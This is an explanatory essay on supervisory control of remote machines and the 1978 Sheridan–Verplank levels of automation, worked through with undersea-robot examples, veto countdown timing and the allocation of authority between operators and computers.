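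Sheridan and Hennessy also matched the loops to events in a plant. Normal running, including small changes to the settings, takes place in the innermost loop. Minor faults and routine starts and stops involve the middle loop, and major faults involve the slowest. Serious failures are hard to handle partly because they call for new plans, which people normally make over hours or days but may have to make within minutes.

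Hawley and colleagues based an order of training on the loops. New operators would first learn to monitor and intervene, then to teach the computer, and finally to plan, with periods of ordinary work in between. An advantage of this order is that it starts with the most frequent activities. But frequency doesn't make monitoring easy, and an operator who has never written a program may not know how one is likely to fail.

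### One supervisor, several machines

When a machine can work alone for a while, its supervisor has time to supervise another. If each undersea vehicle works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of the operator's attention, it occupies the operator for two minutes in every twelve, so in principle one person can run six vehicles.

One operator could handle six vehicles only if they needed help exactly in turn. In practice they need it at irregular times, so some would have to wait while the operator helped others. With four vehicles, the operator would be busy for eight minutes in twelve, with four to spare. It would then be more useful to ask which vehicle to help first when two or three need it.

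Researchers at MIT studied this question in the late 1970s with aircraft pilots in mind. Sheridan compared the pilot of an automated aircraft to a company manager with a large staff, except that a manager who sees trouble coming usually has at least a few minutes to think. Sheridan and Tulga, in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, turned the problem into a computer game. Rectangular blocks representing tasks moved across a screen towards a deadline. A block's height showed the task's importance, and its width showed how much work remained. The player worked on one block at a time by holding a cursor level with it, which made the block narrower and earned points. Any block that reached the deadline disappeared.

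In the basic version, new tasks appeared in each of three rows about every 20 seconds. Each task needed five seconds of work and reached the deadline after 50 seconds. Three people played for 400 seconds under each set of conditions:

| Condition | Average share of the available points |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 93% |
| Deadline after 20 seconds instead of 50 | 89% |
| New task every 15 seconds in each row instead of 20 | 80% |
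| Ten seconds of work per task instead of five | 65% |

Extra work did a lot of harm, much more than shorter deadlines, which did little. The timing of the tasks helps explain why. In the basic version, a task arrived about every seven seconds and took five, so the players could nearly keep up. The work filled all the available time when tasks arrived every five seconds on average, and nobody could have finished it all when each task took ten seconds. This suggests that someone supervising several vehicles would benefit more from spending less time on each request than from getting earlier warning of it.

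Sheridan and Tulga also wrote a program that played the game. It worked out the best order for all the tasks on the screen, started on the first, and recalculated whenever a new one appeared. Sheridan and Tulga could set it to give later steps in its plan less weight than the next one. The program did best with full weight on the later steps when all the tasks were on the screen from the start, but when new tasks kept arriving, a small discount slightly improved its results on some runs.

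For example, one task might be worth 10 points and expire in 5 seconds, while another is worth 50 points and expires in 12. Each takes 5 seconds. A careful planner does the small task first, because there is time for both, and expects 60 points. At 6 seconds, another 50-point task appears, also expiring at 12 seconds. The planner is busy with the first large task until 10 seconds, which leaves too little time for the new one. A player who did the large task first would have lost the small one but would be free when the new one appeared, and would finish with 100 points.

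Sheridan and Tulga concluded that a person with a lot to do, little time and new tasks constantly arriving should not plan too far ahead. Such a person should mostly do the most important task first, even if a less important one is about to expire.

Tulga and Sheridan (1980), in *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*, extended the model by adding an estimator and limits on response time and on how much weight the model gave to the future. The model fitted people's behaviour on the task reasonably well under various conditions. The results also suggested hypotheses about how people plan ahead and about mental workload.

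The game was easier than real supervision in at least two ways. Each block displayed its importance and deadline, whereas an alarm from a vehicle may be trivial or the start of a disaster. Players could also switch between blocks by moving a cursor, but an operator who switches vehicles has to remember or work out what the second one was doing, which takes up some of the two minutes.

### What the arrangement depends on

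The division of work depends on the job separating into fairly independent subgoals. An arm on a free-swimming vehicle is a difficult case. Suppose one task-interactive computer holds the vehicle still while another makes the arm pull on a nut with a force of 50 newtons. The pull accelerates a 500-kilogram vehicle at 0.1 metres per second squared. Without water resistance or thrust, the vehicle would move 20 centimetres in two seconds. When the thrusters push back, the force on the nut changes, and the arm's computer responds to a change that the vehicle's computer caused.

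Neither computer has made a mistake, and the operator is too far away to coordinate them in time. The computers have to exchange information directly, or one computer has to control both the arm and the vehicle. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan complained that engineers still treated the two as separate control problems, although infants easily learn to coordinate their arms and bodies.

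The supervisor also depends on accurate reports. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguished a computer that measures the effect of its actions from one that turns the operator's command into detailed movement commands and sends them without checking the result. The supervisor may not know which kind is in use. Both can report that a job is complete, but a report from the second kind means only that it sent the commands.

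Even a computer that does check can report a false success if its model leaves out what happened, as Brooks's program would if the hand slipped off the nut. Sheridan's 1984 report describes this problem more generally. A model may be very definite about the world and still be wrong, so he measured how definite it is separately from how well it agrees with the truth. If a model gives a possibility a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' rule, because the rule multiplies the old probability by the weight of the new evidence.

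A false report can do much more harm than a missing nut. According to Hawley and colleagues, the American Patriot air-defence system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while running automatically under an operator's supervision. But misclassified tracks also led it to attack friendly forces, particularly in the second war. An operator who sees only the computer's classification has little to check it against.

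Sheridan and Hennessy recommended letting operators choose between summary displays and displays that give more direct contact with the details of the task. They also warned that if the human-interactive computer uses a capability the operator doesn't know about and doesn't explain it, the operator will mistake its correct action for an error and may interrupt it.

The task-interactive computer has to perform well enough to run unattended. If the nut program needed the operator's approval after each of five half turns, a vehicle 6,000 metres down would wait about 8.4 seconds each time for the signals to travel and the operator to respond. That would add about 42 seconds to a 40-second job. The operator would also have to stay at the display throughout, with no time to supervise a second vehicle.

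A competent lower level can also protect the system from the supervisor's mistakes. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that the more levels an instruction passes through, the wider its effects and the greater the chance that a bad one will cause a loss of control. They made an exception for systems whose lower levels interpret general commands in the light of local conditions. If the operator orders the arm to swing left and a bracket is in the way, the task-interactive computer should stop the arm at the bracket.

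### From Spacelab to Mars

ROTEX, a German experiment on the space shuttle *Columbia* in 1993, tried a design much like Sheridan's. Niemeyer gives the round-trip delay as six to seven seconds. The robot used its own sensors to control its movements. On the ground, a simulation reproduced the robot, its sensors and its surroundings, without the delay. Operators could test and adjust a task there before sending it up, and data from the real robot could then correct the simulation. The simulation was close to the planning simulator Sheridan had wanted for the human-interactive computer.

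The same German space agency let the operator control an arm directly when it had a faster link. Its ROKVISS arm, which worked outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a delay of only about 20 milliseconds. That was short enough for a fairly fast control loop to pass through the operator on the ground, who could feel the forces on the arm.

People on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover in real time, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, moves at up to about 4 centimetres per second. With a delay of ten minutes each way, it could travel 48 metres between photographing a dangerous rock and receiving a command to stop. Niemeyer wrote that, with earlier Mars rovers, people on Earth defined the goal of a movement and the rover used its own sensors to reach it. Perseverance works in the same way,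 mapping the ground ahead with its cameras and steering around obstacles on its own.

The fast control loop still runs on the remote machine, in this case the Perseverance rover, and people still set the goals, as Sheridan proposed. But the outer loop, which runs through the human operators, is much slower than in his undersea examples. The operators usually send instructions for a Martian day and study the results afterwards, so they can't intervene during a drive. Sheridan expected one person to supervise several machines, but a whole team plans Perseverance's work.

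## What did the 1978 scale say?

At level 1 of the 1978 scale, the person finds the possible actions, chooses one and starts it. At higher levels, the computer takes over these tasks one by one. Above those levels, the person can no longer stop the action, and higher still may not be told about it. At level 10, the computer decides whether to act at all and whether to tell anyone.

Sheridan recalled in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular idea that a system was either automated or not. When critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them, Sheridan replied that the 1978 report was never meant to provide it.

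### The original table

The original scale was much fuller than the list of ten short sentences that most people know. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a critique of the whole idea of levels, it filled three pages and had three columns. The first column described how the person and the computer interacted, the second listed the person's functions, and the third listed the computer's. At each level, arrows between the second and third columns showed which function depended on which.

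Sheridan and Verplank called the table "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". The title limits the table to one such step, which is roughly one choice that leads to one action. An undersea repair involves dozens of these steps.

Brooks's nut-removal job contains at least two kinds of decision. The operator decides to remove a particular nut and presses a button, which is a decision at level 1. After each half turn, the computer decides, without input from the operator, whether to turn the nut again or stop. That decision belongs near the top of the scale. The arm therefore works at two very different levels within a minute, so it makes little sense to give the whole arm a single number.

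Johnson and colleagues point out that level 10, the top of the scale, meant full autonomy for only one step of the job. A computer that sets the arm's grip force without consulting or informing anyone could be at level 10 for that step, even if the operator makes every other decision.

A footnote to the table allowed for variations outside the ten levels. For example, the operator could type in the possible actions and leave the computer to choose among them.

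### The six behaviour elements

Sheridan and Verplank described the levels in terms of six acts, which they called behaviour elements:

- **Request options:** the person asks the computer for the possible actions.
- **Get options:** the person or the computer finds out what the possible actions are.
- **Select action:** the person or the computer chooses one of them.
- **Approve action:** the person agrees that the chosen action may go ahead.
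- **Start action:** the person or the computer sets the action going.
- **Tell:** the computer reports to the person what it did.

Johnson and colleagues divide these actions into two groups. Getting options, selecting one and starting it are the task itself, and one party could do all three alone. Requesting, approving and telling are ways of coordinating the work, so they only make sense when there are two parties.

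Of the coordinating acts, only the person can request and only the computer can tell. Johnson and colleagues infer from this that Sheridan and Verplank assumed that the person begins the exchange and has some duty to monitor it.

To show how the arrows worked, Johnson and colleagues redrew level 6 and added the reporting step from level 8, so that a single row contained all six elements. The person requests options, and the computer gets them. The person asks for a selection, and the computer selects. Once the person approves, the computer starts the action. If the person asks for a report, the computer tells them what it did. Most of the arrows are solid, because one act enables or prevents another. The arrow for the report is dashed, because the action can go ahead even if nobody asks about it.

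The elements do not include "stop", as Johnson and colleagues noticed, even though level 6 depends on the person being able to stop the computer. They also do not include noticing that a decision is needed.

A later scheme makes that second gap easier to see. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) described the 1978 levels as assigning five functions (gets, selects, starts, approves and tells) to either the human or the computer. Its own ten levels, intended for factories, remote-controlled machines, air traffic control and cockpits, used four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Monitoring comes before anything in the 1978 list, and implementing means carrying out the action, not just starting it as in the 1978 list. The 1978 elements therefore cover a fairly short stretch,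 from the search for options to the start of the action, plus a possible report.

### Who does what at each level

The table below gives the assignments for each level, and its last column shows how close each entry is to the 1978 wording. The quoted phrases at levels 6 and 8 come from Johnson and colleagues' adaptation of the original. Levels 1 to 4 follow two later paraphrases, one in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) and one in slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft. The original wording of levels 5, 7, 9 and 10 is unconfirmed, and those entries are reconstructed from the six elements and later versions of the list.

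| Level | Gets the options | Selects | Approves | Starts | Who tells whom | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | No separate approval | Human | Nobody | Paraphrase |
| 2 | Computer | Human | No separate approval | Human | Computer shows human the options | Paraphrase |
| 3 | Computer | Human, after a suggestion from the computer | No separate approval | Human | Computer shows human the options and its suggestion | Paraphrase |
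| 4 | Computer | Computer | Human, who may or may not act on the choice | Human | Computer shows human its choice | Paraphrase |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Human, who must say yes | Computer, once the human approves | Computer shows human its choice and waits | Unconfirmed |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Human has a veto only | Computer, unless the human stops it | Computer informs human "in plenty of time to stop it" | Partly quoted |
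| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer always tells human afterwards | Unconfirmed |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer tells human afterwards "only if the human asks" | Partly quoted |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer tells human afterwards only if it decides to | Unconfirmed |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer, if it decides to act at all | Computer tells human afterwards only if it decides to | Unconfirmed |

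The two paraphrases differ on level 1. In the GSAW slides, the human performs the entire task without automation. In *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, the human does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. The second reading suits an undersea arm better, because a supervisory-controlled arm always has a computer to carry out commands. It also explains why pressing the button for Brooks's nut program counts as level 1 even though the computer makes all the movements, since the operator has already made the decision.

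Getting the options, selecting one and starting the action can be divided between a person and a computer in eight ways. The scale uses only four of them, because the computer always takes over the jobs in that order. From level 5 upwards, the computer does all three, so these six levels differ only in how much the person can approve or veto, what the person is told, and, at level 10, whether the computer has to act.

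### A leaking valve

Suppose an undersea vehicle is holding its arm in front of a valve on an oil line, 1,500 metres down. Oil is escaping from the joint on the valve's outlet side at 2 litres a minute. The arm can do one of three things:

- **Tighten the bolts on the joint.** This takes five minutes, so about 10 litres escape, and oil keeps flowing through the line.
- **Close the valve.** This takes two minutes and loses at most 4 litres, but it also shuts off the line.
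- **Fit a clamp around the joint.** This takes 20 minutes and loses 40 litres, and oil keeps flowing.

The programmers have set the computer to select the action that loses the least oil, so it will always select closing the valve. But the operator has just heard that a pump is still pushing oil towards the valve, and the computer has no data about the pump. If the arm closes the valve now, the pressure could burst a weaker joint further back.

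The computer's choice is therefore bad at every level, and the operator knows it, but the levels differ in how much the operator can do about it. In this example, the operator has already asked the computer for help with the leak at levels 2 to 9, so "doing nothing" means doing nothing after that request.

### Levels 1 to 4: the operator starts the action

At level 1, the operator sees the camera picture and the usual readings, but no list of actions. They have to think of the three possibilities themselves and could easily forget the clamp in the tool rack. Because of the pump, they decide to tighten the bolts and press the button for a bolt-tightening program. The operator can prevent any of the three actions by not starting it. If they do nothing, the arm stays still and the leak continues at 120 litres an hour.

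Level 2 adds the on-screen list of all three actions, with the time each will take and the oil it will lose. The operator chooses one and starts it, and can rule out closing the valve by picking something else. The list is a helpful reminder about the clamp, but an operator who relies on it may overlook an action that it leaves out. If the operator never chooses, the oil keeps leaking.

At level 3, the same list appears with "close the valve" marked as the computer's suggestion. The operator can ignore it and tighten the bolts, but may need some confidence to do so, because the screen shows a loss of 4 litres for the suggestion and 10 for the bolts, and nothing about the pump. Again, nothing moves until the operator starts something, so the joint keeps leaking if the operator does nothing.

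The list disappears at level 4. The operator now sees one action, closing the valve, and either carries it out or doesn't. If they refuse, the valve stays open, but the bolts don't get tightened because the computer hasn't offered that option. To get them tightened, the operator would have to ask for another selection or decide at a lower level. If they neither accept nor refuse, the valve stays open and the leak continues, just as at level 1.

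### Levels 5 and 6: the computer starts it, after giving notice

One of the scale's two large changes comes between levels 4 and 5, where the job of starting the action passes from the person to the computer.

The change from level 4 to level 5 can look trivial on the screen. At both levels, the operator reads "close the valve" and presses a button. At level 4 the button starts the action, while at level 5 it approves the action and the computer then starts it. The operator can still prevent the action by withholding approval, and doing nothing still leaves the valve open and the joint leaking.

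The difference matters when time passes between the approval and the action. Suppose the pump is off when the operator approves at 10:00. A strong current is pushing the vehicle around, so the computer waits until 10:04 to begin. At 10:02, somebody on the platform switches the pump on. At level 4, the operator would have waited for the current to drop and could have checked with the platform just before pressing the start button. At level 5, the operator would have to notice the change and withdraw the approval before 10:04. The six elements include no act for withdrawing approval, so the designer would have to add one.

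At level 6, with the pump running as in the original example, the screen might show "closing the valve in 60 seconds". The operator can stop the action during that time. If the computer receives no response, it closes the valve, whether the operator agrees, is on the phone, or has lost the link to the vehicle. Level 6 is the lowest level at which the computer's choice goes ahead without any response from the operator.

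The phrase "in plenty of time" doesn't specify a number, so a designer has to work one out. Suppose the vehicle sends the notice together with a new picture. The picture takes nine seconds to arrive over Verplank's acoustic link. The operator then takes 20 seconds to read the notice, study the picture and remember the pump, and the veto takes one second to reach the vehicle, for a total of 30 seconds.

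A 60-second countdown therefore leaves half a minute to spare. With a 20-second countdown, the arm would already be turning the valve when the veto arrived, so the system would be working at level 7, regardless of how the designer classified it.

Even then, the operator might save the situation, because the arm needs two minutes to close the valve and a good control system would let the operator interrupt it before it finishes. The scale doesn't include this interruption, because it covers the decision to start the movement, and interrupting it is a separate decision.

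### Levels 7 to 10: the operator hears afterwards, if at all

The other large change comes between levels 6 and 7. At level 6, the computer informs the operator before it acts. From level 7 upwards, it reports only afterwards, and at the highest levels it may not report at all. The operator therefore has no chance to use their knowledge of the pump to prevent the mistake. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the valve closes whether or not the operator does anything.

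An operator who happened to be watching the camera picture could see the arm move and hit a panic button like the one on SUPERMAN, but the ten levels don't include such emergency equipment.

At level 7, the computer has to report what it did, so it displays the message "valve closed". The operator can phone the platform to stop the pump, or order the arm to reopen the valve, which would take about another two minutes. Either might limit the damage, but the pressure has already been rising. If the operator does nothing, the valve stays closed and the pump keeps running.

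At level 8, the computer doesn't volunteer what it did, but it must answer if the operator asks. Asking promptly leaves the operator almost as well off as at level 7. An operator who doesn't ask may first learn about the closed valve from the platform, after the other joint has burst.

At level 9, the computer decides whether to tell the operator, so asking is no longer enough. In practice, this "decision" would follow a programmed rule, such as to report failures but not routine successes. The computer has met its goal of stopping the leak with the least loss of oil, so under that rule it has nothing to report. The operator can't prevent the closure, and unless they check the valve themselves, they may not find out about it in time to help.

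At level 10, the computer also decides whether there is a job to do. The operator may not have asked for help or even noticed the leak. A sensor shows the pressure dropping, and the computer works out whether 2 litres a minute is worth acting on. The operator has no say in whether it closes the valve or leaves the joint leaking, and the computer doesn't have to report either. If the operator does nothing and the screen stays blank, they can't tell whether the valve is open or closed, or whether there was ever a leak.

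## Why do the levels turn on who proposes, who decides and who may veto?

The scale treats the person as a supervisor and the computer as a subordinate, and a supervisor with a capable subordinate mostly has to decide what the subordinate may do without asking. This explanation is partly an inference, because the reasons on record explain why Sheridan and Verplank wanted levels between manual and automatic control, but not fully why those levels differ in permission rather than in skill.

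### The reasons on record

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Sheridan (2014) was still arguing against this idea 36 years later in *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers. He wrote that the long debate about whether operators should stay "in the loop" was about which level of automation to use, and that "this is not a binary choice".

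Another reason was that nobody yet had a fully autonomous robot for undersea work, where failures were expensive. Johnson and colleagues read the levels as a response to this, because a designer could get some of the benefits of autonomy without a machine that could do everything.

Supervisory control takes its name from a comparison with a workplace. Sheridan and Hennessy also made the comparison, describing the computer as "akin to a knowledgeable human staff member".

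The scale probably also divides its levels this way because of conditions at sea, where errors can be expensive. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the operator's time, but a bad movement can break the manipulator arm, so the right to start an action matters most. This fits the scale's two large changes, where the computer gains the right to start the action and where the person loses the chance to stop it.

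The other likely reason is that asking permission and reporting back are slow over a delayed link. With an 8-second round trip to a vehicle 6,000 metres down, asking permission for 100 small decisions in an hour means more than 13 minutes of signal travel. This would explain why the scale distinguishes between a computer that always reports, one that reports when asked, and one that decides for itself whether to report. But this inference is weaker, because managers make the same distinctions with staff in the next room.

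### What people and machines do better

Another way to describe partial automation had been available since 1951. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprinted its eleven statements, which come to this:

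| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying large forces smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
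| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Brooks and Sheridan reasoned similarly when they had a person find the nut and a computer turn it.

But the list doesn't settle whether the computer should ask before it starts turning. A designer who has given the turning to the computer still has to choose between a button that starts it, a request for approval, a countdown and a report afterwards, and the ten levels describe these choices.

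The list also dates quickly. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they couldn't foresee what machines would be able to do, and Sheridan later called the list obviously out of date because computers had overtaken people in several categories. A level such as "the computer acts only if the person approves" doesn't date in this way, because its meaning doesn't depend on whether the computer or the person is better at the job.

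Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on systems that shift work between people and computers, reported another objection. Sheridan argued that using the list requires data about the particular situation, which designers mostly don't have. He wanted to keep the facts about what people and machines each do best but drop the comparison, since they complement each other.

de Winter and Dodou defended the list as a general theory of why people automate things. In their view, it captures the main regularity, which is that people automate a function when a machine does it better. They also pointed out that its authors knew that cost, training and the upkeep of skills mattered too. This is a reasonable defence of the list as an explanation, but it doesn't make the list a substitute for a scale of permissions.

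### A scale of machine skill

A designer could instead rank machines by how difficult their work is. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) uses such a ranking, adapted from Jens Rasmussen's later work on types of human behaviour. The lowest level is skills, such as keeping an aircraft level. The next is rules, such as finding the right procedure when an engine warning light comes on, followed by knowledge, such as judging whether a plane without engines can reach an airport. Cummings added expertise at the top, for people who have used their knowledge in very different conditions.

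The ranking helps a designer decide what a computer can take over. Cummings thought skills were the best candidates, provided the sensors were reliable and there was little uncertainty. She gave the example of self-driving mining trucks, which steered so consistently they wore ruts in the road, so engineers had to program some variation into their steering.

Cummings described the ten levels as dealing mainly with who has the authority to make the final decision. This is separate from skill, since even a highly skilled machine could need permission for everything it does, while a device as simple as a thermostat has complete authority when it switches on a boiler without anyone's approval.

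### The same machine with different authority

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against attack, shows the difference. Inagaki described three of its modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the weapon, but an operator has to press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without any action by the operator, because an attack may leave too little time to respond.

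Suppose two ships have Aegis systems with the same radar, computers and missiles, but one is in automatic special and the other is fully automated. They detect the same kind of threat and choose the same response. The first ship fires only if its operator presses a button, while the second fires even if its operator does nothing. On the 1978 scale, the first is at level 4 or 5, depending on whether pressing the button counts as starting the action or approving it, and the second is at level 7 or above.

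Authority can also change during a single journey. Inagaki's example is an airliner's automatic navigation, which has separate functions for route and height. Pilots usually handle both during take-off, may let the computer control height during the climb, often let it control both while cruising, and may take one back for the landing. The computer's ability doesn't change between these phases. If designers had to assign each function permanently to either the pilots or the computer, based on which was better at it, they would have four possible designs, none of them practical.

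Johnson and colleagues made a related distinction between self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. In their version of level 6, the computer can do the whole task, so it is fully self-sufficient. But it takes each step only when the person asks or approves, so it has no self-directedness. Calling it "semi-autonomous" because 6 is near the middle of the scale hides both facts. Shneiderman (2020) later proposed rating automation and human control separately, so that a design could rate high on both.

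However, a system's capability does limit its authority. TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Pilots should respond within five seconds, but they can disregard an instruction if they are certain it is wrong. Inagaki put TCAS at level 4, partly because it cannot move the aircraft's controls. Its designers would have to connect it to the controls, not just change the rules, before they could raise it to level 6.

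### Four different powers

The workplace comparison makes it easier to see how much each power matters. Suppose a ship needs a new pump, and the chief engineer's deputy knows more about pumps than the chief does.

If the deputy may only propose, he can recommend a pump model, but no pump arrives until the chief orders one. The deputy still has influence, because a busy chief will often order whatever he recommends.

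If the deputy needs the chief's approval, the chief can both cause the purchase and prevent it. Of the arrangements in which the deputy places the order, this one gives the chief the most control but also takes the most attention, because every order waits for an answer, even those the chief would have accepted without a thought.

If the chief has only a veto, the deputy might write, "I'm ordering this pump at noon unless you object." The chief can prevent the purchase but no longer has to approve it. This saves time when the deputy is usually right, but the veto works only if the chief reads the message before noon.

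A chief who is told afterwards can't cause or prevent the order, but can return the pump or give the deputy different instructions next time. The value of being told therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A report that the arm has moved a camera is nearly as good as a veto, because the operator can move it back, but a report that it has cut a cable is much less useful.

Similarly, Johnson and colleagues asked whether the power to start an action or the power to tell someone about it has the higher value. They answered that it probably depends on what the computer is starting or reporting. On an inspection job, a routine camera movement may matter far less than the message that the camera has found a crack.

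Approval also does little good if the approver can't judge the proposal. Bainbridge objected that human monitors can't check decisions that a computer makes faster and with more information. This applies to approvers too, although they can take as long as they need to answer, which reduces the problem of speed. A chief who knows nothing about pumps and signs every order has no good basis for refusing one, despite having the formal power to do so.

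### What happens when nobody answers

The most important difference between approval and veto is that, if the person says nothing, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, but one that the person can only veto goes ahead.

An operator who doesn't respond to a proposal may have looked at it and been content with it, but may also be undecided, asleep or busy with another vehicle. The message may never have arrived. The computer can't distinguish these cases, so the designer has to choose in advance whether it will sometimes act without the operator's approval or sometimes fail to act when the operator was content with the proposal.

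A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the computer's proposed action is wrong when nobody answers. Let *C* be the cost of carrying out a wrong action and *M* the cost of failing to carry out a right one. Under a veto, silence costs *p* × *C* on average. Under approval, it costs (1 − *p*) × *M*. The veto is therefore cheaper when

*p* < *M* / (*M* + *C*)

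Suppose that a wrong movement would do £200,000 of damage to an undersea arm, while waiting for approval would waste £2,000 of ship time. A veto is cheaper than required approval only if the computer is wrong less than about 1% of the time. With an unreliable computer and an expensive arm, the designer should require approval. This suggests that the right to start an action mattered most to the MIT group.

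Inagaki described an automatic system that stops combat aircraft from flying into the ground. It first warns the pilot to pull up, and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard enough. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and pulls up by itself, which puts it at level 6. If an unnecessary pull-up cost £5,000 in spoilt training and a crash cost £50 million, giving the pilot a veto would be cheaper than requiring approval, even if 99% of the warnings were false. The system can also act when the pilot has blacked out and can't approve anything.

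The probability *p* has to be the probability that the computer is wrong while the operator is silent, which may be higher than its usual error rate. If a storm interrupts the link and also pushes the vehicle off position, the computer is most likely to be wrong just when the operator can't object. A designer can address this by having the vehicle check for a regular signal from the ship. While the signal arrives, the computer treats silence as approval. If the signal stops, the arm holds still and waits for explicit approval. This works for an arm that can safely stop, but it wouldn't help the aircraft.

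The default also affects speed and workload. Inagaki and two colleagues used a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor with a burst steam generator tube to compare levels 5, 6 and 7. They varied their assumptions about the reliability of the operators and the automation. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time for the procedure, while level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. The simulation used a model of human attention rather than real operators, so the results are only suggestive, but they show that the best default can depend on whether the designer wants to reduce time or mental workload.

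### How long a veto has to last

A veto is useful only if the person has time to use it. The countdown runs on the machine, so it has to cover every step between sending the notice and receiving the reply:

*w* ≥ *d* + *s* + *h*

Here *w* is the length of the countdown, *d* is the round-trip signal delay, *s* is the time it takes to transmit the information the operator needs, and *h* is the time the operator needs to notice, understand and respond.

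For a vehicle 6,000 metres down that sends one crude picture over the acoustic link in Verplank's study, reasonable figures are:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The vehicle transmits the picture | 8 s |
| The signal travels up | 4 s |
| The operator notices the alert and turns to the screen | 10 s |
| The operator studies the picture and works out what the action would do | 25 s |
| The operator decides and presses the stop button | 5 s |
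| The veto travels down | 4 s |
| **Shortest usable countdown** | **56 s** |

With a countdown of less than 8 seconds, a veto would arrive too late even if the operator pressed the stop button the instant a warning appeared. With 20 seconds, the full picture would be on the screen after 12 seconds and the operator would have to send the veto by 16, which leaves four seconds to look at the picture and decide. The stop button would work, and the system's documents could truthfully mention a right of veto, but the operator would have to guess whether to use it.

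Whether a countdown gives the operator enough time to veto an action depends on the communication link. Suppose the designers test the vehicle on a cable, where signals and pictures arrive almost at once, and choose a 45-second countdown. The operator needs 40 seconds, so the veto works. If they then switch to the slower acoustic link without changing the software, the countdown is 11 seconds too short, and a system that was at level 6 in the tests is in practice at level 7.

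A countdown of 56 seconds is enough only if everything goes smoothly. If the operator wants a second picture before deciding, the request takes 4 seconds to go down, the picture takes 8 to transmit and 4 to come up, and studying it takes perhaps another 10, which brings the minimum to 82 seconds. If the veto also gets lost, the operator finds out only when no confirmation arrives after 8 seconds, and has to send it again, so the countdown needs to be 90 seconds. If the operator might also be in the middle of a two-minute job with another vehicle, it needs to be three and a half minutes.

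Sheridan raised the same problem for air traffic control. He asked whether a controller would have time, after the automation warned of a possible collision, to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft. He also noted that some people take much longer than average, especially under stress. A designer who uses the average response time will choose a countdown that is too short for many operators. If a slow operator needs 90 seconds rather than 40, the minimum countdown for the undersea vehicle rises from 56 seconds to 106.

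A longer countdown isn't always possible, because the action may have to happen soon. Suppose a current will push the vehicle into a steel brace in 50 seconds, and backing away takes 10. The computer has to start within 40 seconds, but the shortest usable countdown is 56 seconds, so a veto can't work. The designer can either require approval and accept that the vehicle may hit the brace while the computer waits, or let the computer back away without asking.

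Pilots have even less time when an engine fails during take-off. According to Inagaki, they have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin to slow down. Below a certain speed, called V1, they should generally stop, and above it they should continue. Inagaki concluded from a mathematical analysis that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make this decision. The pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation.

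An alternative was to leave the decision with the pilot but have the display show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, better displays alone didn't make decisions as accurate as shifting authority away from the pilot did.

Inagaki held that the human keeps final authority only up to level 5. At level 6, this is right if nobody responds, because the computer then decides. But an operator who is watching, understands the proposal and has 90 seconds to veto it can prevent the action as surely as one whose approval the computer needs. An operator who has only 20 seconds can't, and may still be blamed for the result. Sheridan wanted developers to have clear guidelines on authority and responsibility, and a reasonable one would be that nobody is responsible for failing to veto an action when they had too little time to do so.

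### The power to draw up the options

An operator who chooses from a list has less control than it seems if somebody else wrote the list. When the computer can filter the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they are, it is hard to say whether the person or the computer holds the power, although Johnson and colleagues pointed out that finding the options looks like a smaller power than selecting one.

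Suppose an undersea vehicle has 60% of its battery left and six welds to inspect. The operator asks the computer which weld the vehicle could inspect next. The programmers have told the computer to leave out any trip that would bring the vehicle back with less than 30%. The computer lists five welds. It omits the sixth because that trip would use 35% of the battery, leaving 25%. But an earlier inspection found a suspicious mark on that weld, and the operator would gladly accept the lower reserve to look at it.

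This is level 2, where the person selects and starts the action. The operator can choose any of the five welds, or none. But the programmers ruled out the best choice months earlier, when they picked 30%, and they may not have thought of that as a decision about welds.

The figure of 30% is partly a judgement about values, because setting it means weighing the risk of losing the vehicle against the risk of missing a crack. Sheridan thought deciding what is good might be the last role left to the human supervisor. He also noted that a computer needs some measure of what is good before it can recommend anything. Whoever chooses that measure therefore takes over part of the supervisor's role, even if the computer never starts an action by itself.

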